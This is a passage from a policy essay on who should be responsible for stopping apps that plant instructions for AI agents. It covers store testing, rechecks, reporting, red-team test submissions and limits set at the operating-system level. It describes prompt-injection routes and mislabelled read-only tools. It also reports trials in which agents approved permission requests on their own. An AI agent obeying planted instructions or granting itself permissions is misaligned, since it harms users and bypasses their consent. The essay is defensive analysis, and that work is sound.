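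One advantage of banning particular text is that the store can quote it to the developer. The store should have to say which words it objects to and where it found them, and give an honest developer the chance to remove them before it imposes a harsher penalty. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already generally requires platforms to give reasons, including the relevant facts, when they remove content or close an account.

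### Testing and rechecking

A duty to test every submission with an agent would produce far too many false alarms. A store should instead test the apps that agents can operate. For Google's assistant, Siddiqui found only 134 such apps. Running ten tasks on each app with three agents would take 4,020 tests. If each test took 153 seconds, the time SkillDetonate takes to test a skill, about seven machines could run them all every day.

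Apple will have a harder job. Thousands of developers have already connected their apps to Siri, and the preview opens this to everyone. Running the same daily tests on 10,000 apps would take about 530 machines. Apple could afford this, but it could also test popular apps daily and others only after a change. People would still have to examine the results.

Defining risk by what agents can do is fairer than defining it by the developer's size. An unknown developer whose app no agent can open would have nothing extra to do. But if testing is slow, small developers who want agents to use their apps will wait while established competitors are already connected. Google's short list causes a more extreme version of this problem because it excludes nearly all apps. The store should pay for the tests and set itself a time limit for completing them.

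Rechecks matter at least as much as the first test. Tsai argues that App Review can't defend against bait-and-switch apps and can only punish the deception afterwards. That is a little too strong, because a reviewer can sometimes find the hidden part in the package. But he is right when the harmful part arrives after approval, and then it matters how long the store takes to act. WIRED, as quoted by Tsai, found that the network of disguised deepfake apps had apparently been publishing for about a year, at times releasing dozens of apps a week.

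A duty to recheck an app after each update would miss most of this problem, because a developer can change what the server sends without updating the app. The store should also recheck at random times, using accounts and devices that don't look like its own. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was doing so, but if it kept records of each test, the independent auditors who already examine very large platforms in the EU could check.

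### Reports and linked accounts

Outsiders found all the disguised apps described earlier, so a good reporting channel is probably one of the cheapest improvements. It should accept reports about particular apps and about weaknesses in the review process, such as Saleh's report, which Apple closed.

The deadline should start when the store receives a report, unlike the UK's 48-hour deadline. The store should have to give a reasoned answer, not remove the app automatically, because competitors could otherwise use false reports to take an app down. Two working days for a first answer and a week for a decision might be reasonable. MySupport's removal within six days would have met that standard.

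While Google investigates a suspected app, it could take a milder step than removal and add the app to Android's list of apps that agents may not operate. People could still use the app by hand. This would harm an innocent developer much less than removal, so Google could act on weaker evidence. It would not stop agents that don't use Android's own framework from operating the app.

Removing one app from a network does little good if the same people have others ready. The 19 fake Meta apps had 19 developer accounts. A store can look for shared code, servers, payment details and designs. Under the UK code of practice, stores are already expected to review a malicious developer's other apps. But shared software code is weak evidence by itself, because honest developers buy templates and hire the same contractors. A store could reasonably stop new downloads of closely matching apps for a few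 days, but it should need stronger evidence, and a person outside the original review team, before closing an account permanently.

### Publishing what review misses

A store can estimate how much its review misses by thoroughly examining a random sample of published apps, but this works badly for rare problems. If one app in 1,000 contained a harmful instruction to agents, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three. Finding those three would take a lot of careful work, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate would still run from about 0.02% to 0.3%.

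Test submissions would give a more useful answer. An independent team, with the store's agreement, would submit apps containing harmless versions of known attacks, such as an instruction to look up the phone's build number. The reviewers wouldn't know which apps were tests, and the team would withdraw any approved test apps before the public could download them. If review missed 30 of 100 such apps, the true miss rate for that set of attacks would probably be between 21% and 40%.

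This measures only the attacks the team thought of, and a store could train its tools to recognise the team's apps, so the team would have to change its methods regularly. Publishing the miss rate by broad type of attack, some months later, would tell attackers little they couldn't learn by submitting apps themselves. The store should also publish its false-positive rate, since it could otherwise lower its miss rate by rejecting more apps.

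Such figures would also help reduce false assurance, the risk that people trust an app more than its review justifies. Apple says in its guidelines that its efforts have made its platforms "the safest for consumers around the world". Users may reasonably take this to mean that an approved app is also safe for their agent, which Apple hasn't shown. Anthropic is more careful, telling users of its directory that "Verification isn't a security audit." That statement is accurate, though it's doubtful that many people read it. A phone store that introduced an "agent-safe" badge without publishing a miss rate would be making a much bolder claim.

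### Who should carry the main duty

There is a strong case for giving stores the main duty. A store sees the app before any user does, knows who submitted it, and can withdraw it from everybody at once. Stores also have the money, since Apple's standard commission on digital sales is 30% in many countries. Apple defends its control over distribution partly on the grounds that review keeps users safe. It would be odd for a company to make that argument and then disclaim responsibility for what review misses.

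An app store can't see a note that a stranger shares privately, and it usually has no control over an agent that runs on somebody's computer. Giving stores the main duty would also give Apple and Google a reason to reject anything unfamiliar, since doing so would do them little harm. Small developers would be harmed most, because they are less able to get a mistaken rejection reversed.

Developers are the only people who know everything they have put into an app, and leaving out a deceptive instruction takes them no effort. Apple already holds developers responsible for the advertising networks and outside code in their apps, and Anthropic's directory terms require developers to guarantee that their software complies with its policy. These contractual duties give a store grounds to act and may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but they don't deter someone who can open another account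 under a new name. Developers can't vet every user's post perfectly, but they can filter posts and mark them as untrusted when passing them to an agent.

The makers of operating systems and agents control the point where an agent acts on the text it reads. A limit there works whether an instruction comes from a dishonest app, a stranger's post or a web page, and nobody has to find the instruction first. It also covers apps from outside the official stores, where store duties have little effect. Apple still has some influence over those apps on iPhones in the EU and Japan, because it reviews them through a lighter check called notarization. The April guidelines applied the ban on hidden features to them too.

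For theft and unwanted actions, the main duty should therefore probably fall on operating system and agent makers. Requiring them to label outside text is easy because it takes little effort, but an agent can still follow a labelled instruction. A firmer duty would be to bar agents from answering permission requests themselves, which they readily did in Wu and colleagues' trials. Anyone with a phone can check whether an agent still does this. Agent makers should also publish how often attacks on their agents succeed when the attacker adapts, just as a store should publish its miss rate.

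These limits don't stop an app from attracting requests with an exaggerated function description or carrying a false safety label. A store is better placed to check both. In Claude, tools marked as read-only can run without asking the user each time, so a developer who mislabels a tool as read-only removes a safeguard. The company running the directory can test whether the label is accurate before it lists the tool.

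Giving operating system makers more responsibility also gives them more power over rival agents. Apple says it will add controls to Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read nearly everything on the computer, and cites the growing risk from AI agents. An agent with that access could leak private messages after reading one malicious instruction. But the change could also put other companies' agents at a disadvantage while Apple builds its own assistant into the same system. The EU's Digital Markets Act generally requires the largest platforms to give rivals access to the features their own services use, but allows security restrictions that are necessary and proportionate. A fair version of the duty would apply the same published test to Siri, Gemini and any outside agent whose developer requests the same access.

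Companies that let their agents use unreviewed tools can pass some of the duty to customers who are able to handle it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* tells administrators of business accounts to monitor for prompt injection when they add their own apps in developer mode. That is reasonable for a company with security staff, but it would be a poor model for phones, where most users cannot see what their agent has read.

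Agent makers could see content that a store's own tests never triggered, which suggests one more duty. When an agent detects an instruction that the user didn't give, its maker could report the text and the app's name to the store. On Pixel phones, Google could do this internally, but a store and an outside agent maker would need an agreed channel. Privacy would limit what they could share, because a suspicious passage may be in a private message. The agent could automatically report text from the app itself, and ask the user before sending anything that another person wrote.
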